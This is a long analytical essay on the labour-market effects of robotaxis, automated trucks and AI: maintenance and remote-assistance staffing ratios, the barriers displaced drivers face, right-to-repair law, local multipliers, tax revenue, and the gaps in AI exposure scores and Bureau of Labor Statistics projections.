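Neither Waymo nor Tesla gives a headcount for its depots. In its letter to the senator, Waymo mentions "thousands of jobs" in America and "hundreds of job opportunities" in the cities it serves. The jobs it lists include mechanics, cleaners, security guards and facilities managers, but also test drivers and the electricians and builders who construct the depots. The construction work ends when a depot is finished.

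*Opportunity AV* (2024), a projection for the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, comes closest to giving a ratio of maintenance jobs to vehicles. It estimates 190 jobs for every 1,000 driverless vehicles: 95 in development and production, 30 in distribution, and 65 in maintenance, upgrades and repairs. Chamber of Progress' *New Study* (2024) uses this estimate to project more than 114,000 jobs over 15 years.

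The ratio of 190 jobs per 1,000 vehicles applies to vehicles built in a year, not to vehicles on the road. The forecast assumes nine million vehicles built over 15 years, or 600,000 a year, and 600 × 190 gives exactly 114,000 jobs. Only 39,000 of those (600 × 65) are in maintenance, upgrades and repairs. If all nine million vehicles were still running at the end, there would be about four of these workers per 1,000 vehicles, so multiplying the fleet by 65 per 1,000 would overstate the projected maintenance jobs about fifteenfold. Many of the 39,000 would be doing work that mechanics already do on private cars driven by people.

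Robotaxis should need more care than that, because they cover so many miles. Waymo's cars average about 69,000 miles a year each. In *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs* (Burleigh, 2026), co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana gives tyre rotation as an example of the work that people still do. If rotating the tyres takes a technician half an hour every 7,500 miles, and replacing the set takes an hour every 35,000 miles, each car needs between six and seven hours of tyre work a year, and 3,000 cars provide work for about a dozen people.

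Calibration work may shrink as the hardware improves. According to EVwire, an electric-vehicle news site, Waymo's newest system has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, over 40% fewer sensors than the previous one.

### Jobs at a fleet of 35,000

Burleigh cites a 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast of about 35,000 American robotaxis in 2030, when they might account for 8% of the ride-hailing market. The forecast may be low, since Waymo alone had about 4,000 by August 2026, but it provides a fleet size for comparing staffing ratios.

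Waymo's 3,000 cars gave 400,000 rides a week. If human drivers each gave two rides an hour, those rides would take 5,000 full-time drivers. The table uses 2,000 for all support jobs, the smallest number that "thousands" could mean.

| Assumption | Jobs per 1,000 cars | Jobs at 35,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance at Waymo's ratio | 98 | about 3,400 |
| Remote assistance, one on duty per five cars | 840 | 29,400 |
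| Remote assistance, one on duty per three cars | 1,400 | 49,000 |
| All support jobs, if Waymo's 3,000 cars have 2,000 | 667 | about 23,300 |
| Full-time drivers for the same rides | 1,667 | about 58,300 |

The one-in-five ratio comes from the Californian bill on remote workers. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but has since loosened the rule. A ratio that strict would preserve most of the jobs but remove most of the labour savings that make a robotaxi worth building.

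On these assumptions, a robotaxi fleet supports about 40 jobs for every 100 full-time drivers it could replace. The true figure could be higher if Waymo's "thousands" means four or five thousand, or lower once the building work is done. Some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, so the fleet displaces fewer than 5,000 drivers.

### Why drivers don't simply move across

*Is a Driverless Future Also Jobless?*, a policy brief by Groshen, MacDuffie and colleagues (2019), names four gaps that slow displaced workers: skills, geography, workers' lack of bargaining power, and firms' failure to invest. At least the first two are clear in the new jobs around driverless vehicles.

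Depots have to be near passengers, so a San Francisco taxi driver could reach a depot job there. Remote assistants can work anywhere with a good connection. Waymo's centres are in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, where about half of the assistants work for outside vendors. Every other company that the senator asked keeps its assistants in the United States, but usually in one or two places. Aurora (2026), the driverless truck company, has its assistants in Pittsburgh and Coppell, Texas, too far for a trucker in Nebraska to commute.

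Former drivers have some of the skills for remote assistance. Aurora has retrained some of its commercially licensed test drivers for the role, and Tesla looks for people with ride-hailing experience. May Mobility, a smaller company in Michigan, strongly prefers candidates with a relevant bachelor's degree. But at Waymo's staffing ratio, a fleet has fewer remote assistance jobs than jobs of any other kind.

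Calibration and electrical repair take months or years of training. Waymo (2026) is funding scholarships in nine cities for students and people who already work as technicians, so the money isn't aimed at the drivers its cars replace. Aurora's programme with a Dallas training group teaches diagnostics and sensor calibration and is open to workers from all backgrounds.

Even a driver who retrains may earn less. The median heavy truck driver earned $57,440 in May 2024, nearly $8,000 more than the median mechanic. Cleaning vehicles pays far less than either job. Groshen and colleagues estimate that a displaced worker loses between $80,000 and $120,000 over a lifetime, from time out of work and lower pay afterwards.

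The terms of employment also change. Ride-hailing drivers are usually self-employed, own their cars and choose their hours. Aurora's remote assistants are employees who work 12-hour day or night shifts but get benefits and shares. Some depot staff work for a contractor instead of the company whose name is on the car.

Mawakana said that Waymo had not eliminated jobs in the cities where it had operated for a few years. This is hard to test with job counts, because a self-employed driver who gets fewer fares still has a job. Landymore (2026) reports in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* that a drivers' union in Atlanta says robotaxis are pushing down its members' pay. The union has an interest in saying so, but hourly earnings are the right measure for detecting an early effect.

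### One customer instead of thousands

Three thousand private owners may take their cars to hundreds of different garages, but a company that owns 3,000 cars makes one decision about where to service them all, and the garages near its depot may get no work.

AV Fleet Tech, a trade newsletter, reports that Waymo contracts out its maintenance and that each new city needs a partner with a depot, chargers and technicians. Tesla services its own cars. Pony AI, a Chinese robotaxi company, grew its fleet from 270 to 1,446 vehicles in 15 months. It relies on carmakers' after-sales networks for repair and maintenance. A small independent garage would not easily get work under any of these arrangements.

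Repair work moves to fewer, larger sites, though it may still employ as many mechanics per mile driven. A garage owner who loses customers also loses the value of the business. Technicians could gain, because fleet contractors compete with other employers for the same scarce staff.

### When the garage can't get the data

Independent garages can lose work even if cars break down as often as before, because some repairs require access that the carmaker controls. A modern car records faults in its computers, and a mechanic needs the maker's software to read some of them. Certain new parts may also not work until the maker authorises them. A garage without that access can replace a sensor but can't finish the job, so the customer goes to a dealer.

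In 2022 a carmakers' association said that independent repair shops did 70% of repairs on cars out of warranty. If locked software moved a tenth of that work to dealers, then out of every 1,000 repairs, independents would do 630 instead of 700 and dealers would do 370 instead of 300. Dealers would have 23% more work, with no change in the total number of repairs.

Industry statistics count dealers as retailers, so a repair that moves from a garage to a dealer looks like a loss in the car repair industry. An analyst could easily be misled into blaming that loss on electric cars needing less service. The garage owner is worse off, but the mechanic may not be, since dealers pay more.

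Complexity has a similar effect even when nothing is locked. *Mechanics say they're losing business as vehicles get more high tech* (2026), a Detroit News story carried by The Spokesman-Review, reports warnings from analysts and consumer advocates that high-tech features threaten the existence of small family garages. Some of that pressure comes from the cost of equipment and training, which a garage could in principle pay, whereas it may be unable to buy access to locked data at any price.

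#### What the law requires

California tried to prevent this for zero-emission cars. Ratchet+Wrench's *California Air Resources Board Grants Independent Repair Shops Equal Access to Information* (2022) explains that the Advanced Clean Cars II package gave independent garages the same service information and repair procedures for these cars as for petrol ones, and required standardised on-board diagnostics. The carmakers' association supported the information requirement and wanted the federal government to adopt it. The loss of the federal waiver leaves the legal force of these provisions uncertain.

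The United States has no general federal right-to-repair law for cars. Massachusetts passed one in 2012, and in 2014 carmakers agreed to follow similar terms nationwide. That agreement largely left out telematics, the data a car sends wirelessly to its maker. Massachusetts voters extended the state's law to this data in 2020, and Maine voters approved a similar measure in 2023. Carmakers fought the Massachusetts extension in court, and a federal judge ruled against them in February 2025. Members of Congress introduced a national bill, the REPAIR Act, in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but it had not become law by the end of 2025.

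The EU's 2018 regulation on vehicle approval requires carmakers to give independent garages standardised access to diagnostic and repair information for a reasonable fee. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that carmakers could not add their own conditions, such as requiring garages to register and connect to the carmaker's server. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also lets users of a connected product have its data sent to a repairer. The EU's better-known right-to-repair directive of 2024 covers goods such as washing machines and phones, but not cars.

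These laws help an independent garage only when the car's owner wants to use it. Waymo owns its fleet and chooses its own contractors, so its cars would not go to a neighbourhood garage just because the data were open. The laws would matter much more if households bought driverless cars.

### Do automated trucks need more people?

Optimists expect automated trucks to need a lot of skilled support. The 2017 Brookings commentary *Automated trucking's rapid rise overlooks the need for skilled labor* points out that drivers also inspect loads, fix equipment and make deliveries. Drivers made up 60% of the trucking industry's nearly 1.5 million workers at the time, and the rest worked in more than 150 occupations. Truck mechanics used 97 tools on average, compared with about six for all workers.

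The commentary is right that driving is only part of the job. Somebody still has to secure the load, unload it and inspect the truck, so some of the drivers' hours should reappear at terminals and warehouses. The commentary also cites a survey that scores heavy truck drivers' "degree of automation" at 22 out of 100, below the average of 29.6. This evidence is weaker because the score describes how automated the work already is, not how easily a machine could take it over. Aurora began running trucks without drivers in Texas eight years later.

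The roughly 600,000 support workers Brookings counted already had their jobs. They are a reason to expect much of the industry to survive, but automation would have to create new jobs to make up for the driving jobs lost.

American rules allow truck drivers to drive at most 11 hours before a long rest. A driverless truck that ran 20 hours a day would do the driving of nearly two people, so each truck would have to create nearly two support jobs to keep employment unchanged. If each truck needed two thirds of a support worker, as in the robotaxi table, about 108,000 support jobs would replace the jobs of the 294,000 long-distance drivers whom Viscelli considered most at risk. The real number is probably lower, because trucks don't need cleaning after passengers.

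Groshen and colleagues estimate that driverless vehicles would displace between 1.3 and 2.3 million American workers over 30 years. Besides drivers, that total includes insurance adjusters, mechanics and police patrol officers, whom many forecasts leave out. Chamber of Progress' 114,000 jobs would equal between 5% and 9% of the total, and its optimistic scenario of 455,000 between 20% and 35%. However, the estimates cover different periods, and the larger figures include people who build cars that would have been built anyway.

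Despite these numbers, the brief projects that cheaper transport, new suppliers and spending on other goods will eventually bring the economy back to full employment, with unemployment at most 0.13 percentage points higher along the way. The brief, funded by a group that campaigns to reduce American dependence on oil, is mainly concerned with the harm to displaced workers. It projected that this harm would peak between the late 2040s and early 2050s, leaving time for retirements to absorb many of the job losses. If fleets grow faster than the 2019 scenarios assumed, fewer drivers will reach retirement before their jobs disappear.

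## Effects on suppliers, local spending and tax revenue

Groshen and colleagues expect new jobs, many of them well outside transport, to make up for lost driving work. A haulage firm that switches to driverless trucks buys more sensors and software from its suppliers. Shops pay the firm less for freight, so they can lower their prices, which leaves their customers more money for other things. Drivers who lose their jobs buy fewer meals at truck stops and spend less in their home towns. The government collects less income tax from them, though it may collect more tax from the firm.

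Economists have measured several of these effects, mostly for factories or for productivity in general. Some studies find that jobs grow and others that they disappear, so the results look contradictory at first.

### Gains in customer industries

Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, followed 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. They measured technical progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of an industry's output growth that growth in its labour and capital does not explain. Productivity is calculated from employment, so an error in an industry's employment figure would also distort its productivity figure. To avoid this, they used the average productivity growth of the same industry in the other countries. They then used an input-output table to calculate productivity growth among each industry's suppliers and customers.

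| Where employment changed | Average effect of productivity growth, per year |
|---|---|
| The industry that became more productive | −0.22% |
| Industries that buy from it | +0.35% |
| Industries that sell to it | +0.05% |
| All industries, through higher national income | +0.30% |
| Net effect | +0.48% |

Over 37 years, the first row adds up to an employment loss of about 8%. The industries that improved fastest did not sell enough extra output to keep all their workers. Employment grew more elsewhere, so the net effect was a gain of almost a fifth.

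The largest job gains were in industries that buy from the more productive one. When telephone calls or wholesale goods become cheaper, businesses that use them can cut their prices and expand. Telecommunications, wholesale trade, finance and transport created many jobs this way, partly because they sell to service industries that employ many people. Cheaper trucking would probably do the same, so a forecast that counts only drivers and depot staff may leave out the largest gain.

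Suppliers gained hardly anything, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. A more productive firm needs less material for each unit but sells more units, and these effects roughly cancel out. But this is an average over many industries, and individual suppliers can do much better or worse. When farmers replaced horses with tractors, oil companies gained customers and feed growers lost them.

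The 0.30% from higher national income is the least certain figure in the table. Autor and Salomons estimated it from how employment in each industry moves with output in the rest of the economy. Population growth, for example, raises both and could inflate the estimate. Without the 0.30%, the net effect is still a gain of about 0.18% a year.

The economist John Haltiwanger, who commented on the paper, doubted that total factor productivity measures technology well. In the American data, measured productivity fell in 45% of the industries between 1970 and 2007, and it is unlikely that so many of them became worse at production. Measurement errors, regulation and depleted mines and oil wells may explain some of these falls. Autor and Salomons repeated part of their analysis with patents in place of productivity and got similar but less precise results. However, they did this only for the industry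 where the change began, so they did not check the gains in other industries this way.

The study also provides little evidence on the trades around a product. It puts vehicle repair in the same industry as car dealers and petrol stations, so a rise in car sales could hide a loss of repair work. An input-output table of industries does not link a household's purchase of a car to the tyres and insurance the household buys for it, because a household is not an industry. The study does not separate automation from other kinds of progress, such as better materials.

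### Losses around the factory

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared places instead of industries. They studied industrial robots, which are programmable machines that weld, paint and assemble, in 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. Some zones had many jobs in industries that were adopting robots, such as carmaking, and others had few. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries and the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. Using European data kept problems peculiar to American factories from distorting the comparison.

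The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In an area with that increase, the share of people in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and average wages fell by 0.77%, compared with an area with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot.

Some of those jobs were in construction, shops and personal services. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute these losses to factory workers earning less and so spending less nearby. House prices and rents fell as well. About three quarters of the additional people without jobs stopped looking for work and so did not count as unemployed, so the local unemployment rate shows a small part of the damage.

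About two thirds of a robot's cost goes to specialised local firms that install, program and maintain it. The estimate already includes any jobs those firms added in the same area, so the loss of six jobs is a net figure. Income other than wages did not rise noticeably in areas with more robots, which suggests that many owners of the factories and installation firms lived elsewhere.

The finding is fairly robust, since the areas that later got the most robots had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, and the losses remain when the most exposed 1% of areas are left out. Still, the study covers factory robots up to 2007, and most of the work around AI and driverless cars is not in factories.

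#### How many local jobs depend on one other job

The local multiplier is the number of local service jobs that come with each additional job in an industry that sells outside the area. In 2010 the economist Enrico Moretti estimated that each new manufacturing job in an American city creates about 1.6 jobs in local services, such as restaurants, hairdressing and construction. Skilled jobs had a larger effect than unskilled ones because better-paid workers spend more.

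Later estimates are smaller. Jasper van Dijk repeated Moretti's analysis with changes to the method and got a figure closer to one. In 2019, Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland estimated it at roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

The lower multiplier estimates fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot study better. With Moretti's multiplier, six lost jobs would divide into about 2.3 in factories and 3.7 in services. With a multiplier of 0.5, four would be in factories and two in services. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the strongest effects in manufacturing, which is hard to reconcile with the first split.

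These multipliers apply to jobs that bring money into an area, like those of the railway workers in Caliente. A city taxi driver's job is different because the passengers mostly live in the city and their money would have been there anyway. Its effect on local spending depends on how much of the fare stays in the city.

Suppose a passenger pays $20 for a ride and the driver takes home $14. A robotaxi charges $15 for the same ride and pays $4 of it in wages to depot staff in the city. Residents now have $9 to spend instead of the driver's $14: the $4 in wages and the passenger's $5 saving. The passenger is better off, but local shops and garages probably sell less. If the company moves the $4 of work to another state, residents have only the passenger's $5 saving.

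### Why industry and local studies disagree

Suppose a country has 100 towns and a factory in one of them installs robots. The factory cuts 400 jobs, and the town's shops and builders cut another 200 because its residents have less to spend. The factory's products become cheaper everywhere, which creates five jobs in each town.

The country loses 600 jobs and gains 500, for a net loss of 100. An economist who compares the factory town with the others finds a difference of 600, because the town loses 595 jobs while each of the others gains five. Gains that reach every town equally cancel out of the comparison. Treating the 600 as the national loss would give an estimate six times the true figure.

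An industry study that traced every purchase would correctly find a net loss of 100 jobs, but it would not show that one town lost 595 jobs while 99 towns each gained five. It would also count a new job in one town as replacing a lost job in another, although the person who lost the job may be unable to move.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the national effects by adding a model of trade between areas, which allows for cheaper goods and for profits that go to people in other areas. This lowers the estimated loss from six jobs per robot to 3.3, and the estimated wage decline from 0.77% to 0.42%. The local figures come from comparing places, but the national ones also depend on the model's assumptions about how much areas trade and how people spend their income.

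Studies of the same technology can reach different results depending on whether they compare industries or places. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels used the same robot data to compare industries across countries. They found higher productivity and wages and no measurable effect on total hours worked, although less skilled workers' share of those hours fell.

The effect on jobs also depends on the technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no similar losses from other computer equipment, from investment in general or from overall productivity growth. Autor and Salomons averaged all kinds of productivity growth, so their gains may come largely from changes that automated few tasks. Their gain of 0.48% a year should not be applied to AI, which automates many tasks, nor should the loss of 3.3 jobs per robot be applied to every program a company buys.

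A local multiplier overstates the number of jobs that a country gains from a new factory, because some of the service workers who follow it move there from other cities.

### When firms' savings cost other firms customers

Local shops lose sales when a nearby factory cuts its payroll. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask what happens if every firm in an industry does this at once. Their answer comes from a mathematical model, not from data, and depends on these assumptions:

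- The industry has several identical firms, which divide its sales equally.
- AI does a task for less than a worker's wage, and each automated task costs one worker a job.
- Each further task is harder to automate than the one before.
- Workers spend part of their pay on the industry's products, and owners spend none of their profits on them.
- Laid-off workers replace only part of their lost income, through new jobs or benefits.

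When a firm replaces a worker, it keeps the whole saving in wages. The industry loses the money that the worker would have spent on its products, but the firm bears only its own share of that loss. With ten firms, nine tenths of the lost sales fall on its rivals. Each firm therefore automates more than all ten would choose if they decided together:

share automated by each firm = (saving per job − lost sales per job ÷ number of firms) ÷ integration cost

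share that would maximise their joint profit = (saving per job − lost sales per job) ÷ integration cost

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and AI does the job for 30% of that, saving the employer $35,000. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their income and would have spent half of the other $35,000 on the industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry $17,500 in sales. The integration cost, meaning the cost of automating the last and hardest job, is $50,000.

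With ten firms, each automates (35,000 − 1,750) ÷ 50,000, or 66.5%, of its jobs. If they acted together, they would automate 35%. Automating 66.5% raises profits by about $580 for each original job, compared with about $3,060 at 35%, and workers lose more income. A firm with no competitors would also stop at 35%, because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself.

A single firm can't avoid this loss by foreseeing it. If it doesn't automate, it still loses the sales that its rivals' layoffs destroy, and it also gives up its own savings. An agreement among the firms not to automate would be hard to keep because each could save money by breaking it.

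#### Do owners' spending and lower prices make up the loss?

Owners spend some of their profits, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for this in an extension. In the example, leaving aside integration costs, owners would have to spend half of the saving on the industry's own products to replace the lost sales. If they spent a fifth of their profits on those products, firms would still automate 65.7% of jobs, down from 66.5%.

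Owners' spending looks weak here mainly because the model has only one industry, so anything they buy elsewhere counts as lost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that adding more industries would make the problem worse, since laid-off workers buy less from all of them. But owners buy from all of them too. If workers would spend 95% of their pay across the whole economy and, as before, recover 30% of the pay they lose, owners would have to spend or invest 95% of the savings from automation to keep total spending from falling.

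Few owners would spend that much on themselves, but unspent profits usually pay for somebody's buildings or equipment. In a recession, when businesses don't want to invest, some of the money may stay idle. The model therefore seems to describe sudden mass layoffs in a weak economy better than gradual automation in a strong one.

The other main reply is that automation lowers prices. In the basic model, each firm produces the same amount however much it automates, so it cannot attract customers by selling more cheaply, which is the process Bessen credits with the growth of jobs in cotton and steel. In a version where AI also raises output, prices fall but customers still spend the same total on the industry, which is equivalent to assuming a price elasticity of one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that each dollar would then buy more, so their measure of the damage, which is in money,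 understates what customers gain.

The result also reverses if laid-off workers find better-paid jobs. Their extra spending would be spread across all the firms, so each firm would get only a small part of the benefit and the industry would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because past studies show that displaced workers suffer large, lasting earnings losses.

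Acemoglu and Restrepo measured falls in retail and construction jobs, which are evidence that lost spending matters locally. Autor and Salomons found that, nationally, other gains more than made up for the lost jobs over almost four decades. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs may never be large and fast enough for their effect to show. They suggest looking for industries where many firms compete and profits fall during large layoffs.

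If the effect occurs, it would reach trades with no connection to the automated product. For example, a call-centre worker who loses a job to AI may switch to cheaper insurance or put off a car repair, which could leave a garage with less work.

### What governments gain and lose

Automation affects tax revenue by changing who receives income. Suppose a firm replaces $1 million of wages with AI that costs $300,000, and the government taxes wages at 35% and profits at 20%. The government loses $350,000 in tax on wages. If the firm keeps the $700,000 saving as profit, the government collects $140,000 more in tax on profits, leaving it $210,000 worse off. Tax on the AI supplier's income would recover some of that loss if the supplier pays tax in the same country.

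If competition forces the firm to pass the saving on to its customers, they have $700,000 to spend on other things. If 60% of that money becomes wages and the rest profits, the government collects $203,000, plus any sales tax, which reduces its loss. The effect on the government's budget therefore depends on whether customers' savings create other jobs, and on how heavily it taxes wages compared with profits.

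Autor and Salomons found that productivity growth reduced the share of income going to workers by about 10% over the 37 years, or roughly 6 percentage points from about 67%. Gains elsewhere reversed the loss of employment but not this decline. In a country that taxes wages more heavily than profits, more people can have jobs while tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy.

Governments draw on several taxes. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, studied 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. In 2016, taxes on labour, including social security contributions, brought in 31.6% of revenue on average. Taxes on capital, including profits and property, brought in 35.1%, and taxes on goods and services 32.5%.

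Until 2007, the spread of robots was associated with lower total tax revenue. Income from both labour and capital fell, and governments relied less on capital taxes and more on taxes on goods. Robots had no detectable effect on revenue after 2008. Computers and communications equipment had no measurable effect on total revenue in either period. Before 2008, this equipment was associated with fewer jobs but higher wages. Total labour income rose, so labour taxes made up a larger share of revenue.

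Hötte and colleagues conclude that it is short-sighted to worry about public budgets based only on a technology's early years. That may be right, but the change in their results coincides with the 2008 financial crisis. They tested for the crisis's influence, but 19 countries is a small sample for separating the end of an early phase from a deep recession. The two technologies also affected tax revenue differently, so neither is a reliable guide to AI.

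National totals can hide local problems, as they do for jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that people in areas with more robots drew more retirement, disability and other government benefits. House prices also fell there, which reduces a town's property tax revenue unless it raises the rate. The additional profits are taxable mostly where the firms and their owners are, so a town elsewhere gets a share only if the state or national government sends some of the money back.

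Revenue from a tax on the product or its use can disappear even if the economy as a whole does well, as with California's projected shortfall in fuel tax. Robotaxi passengers who put the money they save toward restaurant meals may raise a city's sales tax revenue, but that revenue does not automatically go to the road fund.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that rival firms lose when the job disappears. In the example with ten firms, the tax would be $15,750, enough to cut automation from 66.5% to 35%. They would spend the revenue on retraining or support for displaced workers, which would also reduce the lost sales. A tax on profits would not reduce automation, because the level of automation that gives a firm the highest profit before tax also gives it the highest profit after tax.

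The government would have to know how many jobs each firm had automated, which is difficult when software takes over part of many people's work. Firms might also move the work to a country without the tax. If displaced workers' new jobs or owners' spending replaced more of the lost sales than the model assumes, a tax of that size would stop some automation that would have benefited both workers and customers.

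## What current forecasts of AI and jobs count

Governments, colleges and newspapers mostly use four kinds of forecast when they discuss AI and jobs. Some cannot count a mechanic who loses work because cars break down less often.

| Kind of forecast | What goes in | What comes out | Can surrounding service work change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Lists of each occupation's tasks, with ratings or records of what AI can do | A score or rank for each occupation | Only if AI can do the service workers' own tasks |
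| Task-based productivity estimates | Exposure scores, likely adoption, savings in labour | Growth in productivity and output | No, because single occupations do not appear |
| Official US job projections | Past trends in spending, output and staffing, with some adjustments | Jobs in each industry and occupation in ten years | Yes, if past trends or an analyst's adjustment reflect the change |
| Studies of driverless vehicles | Lists of affected occupations, sometimes with an assumed share of jobs lost | Workers affected or displaced | Yes, for the occupations that the researchers list |

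### Exposure scores

Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock built the best-known exposure score in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They used the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. GPT-4 and people familiar with language models labeled each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Some tasks qualify with the model alone, and others only with extra software built around it. The score has three versions, which count the second group fully, by half or not at all.

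Suppose an office job has 20 tasks, of which four pass the test with the model alone and six more pass with extra software. The job scores 20%, 35% or 50%, depending on whether those six count as zero, half or full tasks. A mechanic might have one task of the first kind, such as writing up an estimate, and two of the second, for a middle score of 10%. If cars later need half as many repairs, the mechanic loses half the work but still scores 10%, because the job has the same 20 tasks.

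Newer scores replace some of the judgement with records of what people ask AI to do. Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, match work-related requests to the tasks in the same database and give more weight to tasks that people hand over entirely. Microsoft's *Working with AI* does something similar with conversations in its Copilot assistant. These scores reflect real use but don't identify who made each request, so a driver who asks a chatbot about a warning light might raise the mechanic's score even if no mechanic uses AI. They also miss repair work that disappears because cars no longer develop a fault, since drivers then have no warning light to ask about.

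*Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), combines five earlier scores, including the three above, and sorts 831 occupations into four groups from low to very high exposure. Because the groups are based on ranks, they could stay the same even if AI became much better at every occupation's tasks. The three scores that rest on judgement also assume that AI is no more capable than mid-2023 models, which current models far surpass.

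BLS warns that a low rating does not mean an occupation is safe. It also notes that all five scores treat an occupation as a bundle of independent tasks and leave out bottlenecks and complements within it. The scores also leave out links between occupations, such as the one a driving examiner's job depends on.

Even among jobs whose tasks AI can do, the scores predict employment poorly because they leave out demand. TechInformed reports that customer service representatives and web developers are both among the 206 occupations in the "very high" group. The Bureau expects customer service to lose 141,800 jobs (5%) by 2035 and web development to grow by nearly 4%.

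Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor Market Impacts of AI* found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects weaker employment growth to 2034 for occupations with higher scores on Anthropic's measure of AI exposure. Anthropic's measure uses Eloundou's exposure ratings. BLS also uses exposure scores, including Eloundou's, to choose which occupations to research for effects of AI, according to its staff presentation *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*. Some agreement was therefore likely, so the projections are not fully independent support for Anthropic's scores.

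Because of that choice, the official projections have the same gap as the scores. An analyst who starts from a list of highly exposed occupations has little reason to look at mechanics or tow truck drivers.

### Estimates of AI's effect on productivity

The economist Daron Acemoglu turned exposure scores into an estimate for the whole American economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used Hulten's theorem, a result about small improvements. If an activity becomes cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of GDP. In his estimate:

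productivity gain = exposed tasks' share of GDP × share of them worth automating × saving in labour × labour's share of cost

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that about 20% of US labor tasks are exposed to AI, that about 23% of those can be profitably automated within ten years, that automation saves about 27% of the labor costs of those tasks, and that labor makes up a little over half of their total cost. Multiplying these figures gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

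Later estimates in the same style are much higher. For the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used Acemoglu's formula with other published values and got 0.07 to 1.24, with a median of 0.68. Anthropic (2025) estimated from Claude conversations that the models of the time could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity if their use spread over a decade. Labour productivity rises faster than total factor productivity because it also reflects extra equipment, and Anthropic has an interest in a high figure. But the gap from Acemoglu's estimate is too wide for either point to explain. The later estimates assume that AI helps with more tasks, spreads faster or saves more time on each one. Acemoglu's inputs came from experiments with early models, so the higher figures now look more accurate.

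These increases change only the values in the formula, which has no term for surrounding service work. Suppose safer driving software saved Americans $10 billion a year in body shop bills. In a $30 trillion economy, that is a gain of about 0.03%, or a twentieth of Acemoglu's ten-year total. The formula would miss this gain because the software reduces the number of dented doors, not the labour needed to repair each one. The estimate would therefore understate productivity growth and leave out the job losses at body shops.

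Acemoglu also estimates effects on wages and inequality, but his method doesn't produce job counts for individual occupations. Job counts for mechanics or help desk workers usually come from the Bureau.

### The Bureau's projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) method can, in principle, trace how a change in a product affects the number of people who service it. BLS projects, in order, the labour force, the whole economy, final demand for each product, each industry's output, each industry's jobs and the jobs in each occupation. If analysts expected households to spend less on car repairs, they could lower projected final demand for repairs, which would reduce the repair industry's projected output, its employment and the number of mechanics.

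The August 2026 projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics already include some of AI's effects on surrounding jobs, and most of these effects are gains. The Bureau expects utilities to add 58,800 jobs by 2035, a rise of 9.8%, partly because data centres need electricity. It expects the industry that covers web hosting and computing infrastructure to add 120,400, a rise of 25.1%. In the staff presentation, the Bureau also expects insecure AI-written code to support demand for testers and security specialists, who do service work around a job that AI has changed.

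Losses in repair work are harder to find in the projections. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* (2026) places most of the expected changes in computing, arts and media, business and office work, sales, and legal services, not in repair. In its projections for 2024 to 2034, BLS expected installation, maintenance and repair occupations as a group to grow by 4.6%, or 301,400 jobs, compared with 3.1% for all occupations. A reasonable explanation for the difference between gains and losses is that data centres already use a great deal of electricity, while driverless fleets are still too small to reduce national spending on repairs.

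#### Technology at its historical pace

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in its projections that technology will keep changing at its historical pace. It says that if technology changed much faster, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

The Bureau still has a reason not to simply assume faster progress. If AI raised productivity by an extra 10% in every industry, and output grew by the same 10%, each industry would need as many workers as before and the job forecasts would not change. They would change only if some industries gained more than others. The Bureau says it has no data on those differences, and that guessing at them would be "highly speculative".

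The argument holds for an even rise in productivity, but it doesn't cover a fall in the need for a service. If cars crash less, body shops may have fewer cars to repair without being any more productive. Output then falls in that one industry. Insurers and safety researchers publish crash and claim rates, so analysts have data on the cause. The main uncertainty is how quickly driverless cars will spread, which an analyst could handle with a low and a high case.

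The Bureau also assumes full employment in the final year of each projection, so the total number of jobs depends on the projected size of the labour force. Any job that AI removes from one occupation therefore has to be replaced by a job in another. The Bureau projects 176.2 million jobs in 2035, up from 170.3 million in 2025, but this increase of 5.9 million cannot be used as evidence against AI reducing employment, because the method assumes full employment from the start.

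#### Why the Bureau left truck drivers alone

Machovec and colleagues also explain why the Bureau decided not to adjust its truck driver projections in the 2010s. The Bureau expected regulation and public concern about safety to slow adoption of the technology, and judged that any effect would come after the short to medium term.

The outcome supports the Bureau's decision, and it would have been hard to do better at the time. Even the researchers most concerned about displaced drivers expected few losses before 2030. The decision was also right for the trades around trucking. The number of drivers and trucks did not fall, so the Bureau missed no indirect losses among examiners and truck mechanics.

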